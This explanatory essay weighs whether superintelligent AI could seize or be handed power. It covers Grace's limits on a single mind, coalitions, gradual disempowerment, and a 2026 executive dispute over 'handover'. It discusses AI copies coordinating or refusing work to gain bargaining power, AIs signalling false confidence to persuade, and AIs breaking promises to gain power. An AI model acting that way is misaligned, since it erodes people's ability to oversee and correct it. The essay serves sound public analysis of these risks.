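Grace also thinks that people overestimate what a single superior mind could do. Someone twice as smart as everyone else earns a larger share of what society already makes, but buys it from the same shops as other people, so their technology is not twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century.

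Developers can copy an AI, but many copies would still lack some of the advantages of a large group of people. Suppose the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, and an AI could think ten times as fast as a person and work around the clock. Each copy would do about 44 years of human work in a year, so about 7,000 copies could match the whole project in that time. But most of the project's workers built and ran factories, and thinking faster doesn't do physical work. Identical copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, which makes them worse than a varied group at noticing errors.

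Grace accepts that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks much depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it goes towards gaining power. AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if together they were as capable as a million human civilisations.

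Grace expects the proceeds of an AI's work to go to its owners, since it needs no wages and may have no right to own anything. Even if it could negotiate, copying would limit what it could ask for, because its owners could run another copy instead. Copies that refused to work except on shared terms would have more bargaining power, as workers in a trade union do.

Employers may also hesitate to use an AI agent when they can't tell what it values. They may prefer people with good AI tools, and Grace thinks agents should be compared with these people rather than with unaided humans. In some areas, there may be little room to improve on what people already do. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

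One objection is that we can't learn much about a superintelligence from human society because humans are too similar in ability. Grace doubts that they are so similar. The gap between the best and worst chess players is about 2,000 rating points, which may be as large as the gap between amateur play and random moves. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not match the world champion until 1997. However, chess players differ partly because some have studied for decades and others have barely learned the rules, so the range of skill in one game is weak evidence about the range of general intelligence.

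### Which human limits would bind an AI

Moderately clever people hold most top positions because success depends on many traits, and few people are outstanding in all of them. If four traits were independent, only one person in 100 million would be in the top 1% in all four. Developers can try to train all four into a single model and then copy it, so this limit should constrain an AI much less than a person. But a candidate may also win because of advantages other than traits, such as citizenship, inherited money, old friends or the legal right to hold office, and an AI could get these only if people granted them or acted on its behalf.

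In Simonton's model, very clever leaders lose followers because they are hard to understand. A chatbot can give each listener a different explanation and repeat it as often as needed, so it should be easier to understand. Some decisions will still be too complicated for anyone to check. People may then refuse to go along, but they may also defer to a system that has usually been right, as they do with doctors. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. If that happens, not understanding AI will make people depend on it rather than stop them from following it.

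Fluent writing is no longer a reliable sign of ability, but an AI can still prove itself on tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. For example, a computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, so nobody has to take the AI's ability on trust. Good intentions are harder to signal. A politician who promises to give up emergency powers after a year risks disgrace, and perhaps prison, by breaking the promise, but it is unclear what an AI would lose by breaking one. Its developer might lose customers, but that gives only the developer a reason to keep the promise. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if people think a cleverer system is better at seeming trustworthy.

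People who persuade others by believing their own exaggerations make worse decisions as a result. An AI system that communicates in text could express great confidence while acting on an accurate estimate, and so get the social benefit of overconfidence without making worse decisions. Listeners can limit that benefit by checking the system's claims and learning to discount its tone. Current models, however, also make plenty of false claims that help nobody.

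Coalitions are probably the most important limit. Hunter-gatherers can drive out a bully who is stronger than any of them by acting together, and people could likewise ban, tax or stop buying an AI that is cleverer than they are. They can already organise against AI projects. Castro cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community, although many of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills, which worried 77%.

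A coalition against an AI needs to form before the AI becomes too useful to give up. People who rely on it for their income or medical care will be reluctant to join, and a government may fear that acting alone would help a rival country. Copies of an AI could also form their own coalition and share information much faster than people can. But AIs from different companies won't necessarily side with one another, and people opposing one AI could have help from other AIs.

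### Power that people hand over

These limits would matter much less if people gave power away. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of their societies without any AI scheming to take it. In their view, firms, states and cultures have mostly served human interests because they could not function without people. Firms need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers. They expect managers and officials to replace people with AI, one job or decision at a time, as it gets better and cheaper. People would still vote and shop, but institutions would have less reason to serve their interests.

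Competition could push even reluctant managers to hand decisions over to AI. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One leaves its decisions to AI and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 7%. After 25 years the first firm will be twice as large as the second. If AI raises the first firm's growth to 20%, it will be twice as large after only about six years.

People might notice and try to stop the process through politics. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the pressures reinforce each other. Firms that profit from replacing people can use some of the money to influence governments and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects much the same outcome even if every AI faithfully does what its user wants. He also makes the much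 stronger claim that humans would be unlikely to survive this loss of influence for long.

The argument avoids the main objections of Zador, LeCun and Patel because it doesn't require AI to have a drive to dominate or to scheme brilliantly. AI would only have to be better value than human workers, even if it weren't far more intelligent. The argument's weak point is the claim that people lose influence when nobody needs their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. No country has ever tried to manage without most of its workers, so we have no direct evidence of whether people would keep their influence.

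Organisations may also find it harder to do without people than the argument assumes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that human-level AI offers a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They think much of today's debate about AI comes from 1990s science fiction.

Personal agents are a small example of delegated power. Companies now sell these AI systems, which people allow to read their email, use their accounts and buy things for them. A user can withdraw the permission, so an agent has little power over any one person. But if 10 million people each spend $200 a month through one company's agents, those agents direct $24 billion a year. If a slight preference for some sellers moves 2% of that spending, those sellers gain $480 million a year at the expense of others.

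If the company chose to favour those sellers, the company has the power. If the preference was an unintended result of training, it is harder to say who has the power, but the other sellers lose just as much. They would also have a strong incentive to learn what the agents favour and adapt to it, as businesses already do with search engines.

### The November 2026 dispute

Some people who build AI expect it to end up in charge. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this the industry's "silent consensus". In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, he presents the argument as his own, not OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball urged the audience to reject the consensus, which he thinks people hold because they find the outcome inevitable rather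 than because they agree it is good.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who expected a superintelligent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want that, but he preferred it to everyone dying, the outcome he feared most.

Other insiders have a more positive view. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reports that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive much less once the figures show that the cars are safer drivers. If AI can also cure diseases and prevent disasters better than people can, they argue, refusing to let it decide would be irrational or even unethical.

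Mills linked this view to earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that "life-critical, safety-critical cases" were ones to turn over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward. But he had also said that people would often want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

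Rival executives publicly took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk has long predicted that humans will become something like pet Labradors, although he also supports connecting brains to computers so that people can keep up.

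Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Even for tasks, he wanted limits where automation threatened severe job losses, or where AI helped build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

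He also complained that his rivals repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes the denial, arguing that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is a rough guess about a group with no clear membership.

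The executives disagree less than they seem to. They all oppose letting AI govern, and they all sell systems that take over more and more work. Their companies also compete for customers and political support, so each executive has a reason to portray the others as careless about human control.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful for clear cases, such as a self-driving car that decides when to brake while the passenger chooses the destination. The comparison with cars also depends on a goal that almost everyone shares and on results that anyone can count. Distributing resources is much closer to governing than to driving, because people disagree about what a government budget is for, and so no safety record could show that an AI had set it correctly.

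Many decisions fall in between. A town might let an AI system check benefit claims for errors, then decide the simple claims, then draft the rules for the difficult ones. Each step could save money and reduce mistakes, and the council might never vote on whether an AI should run the benefits office. If residents later wanted people to make these decisions again, the town would need people who still knew how to make them.
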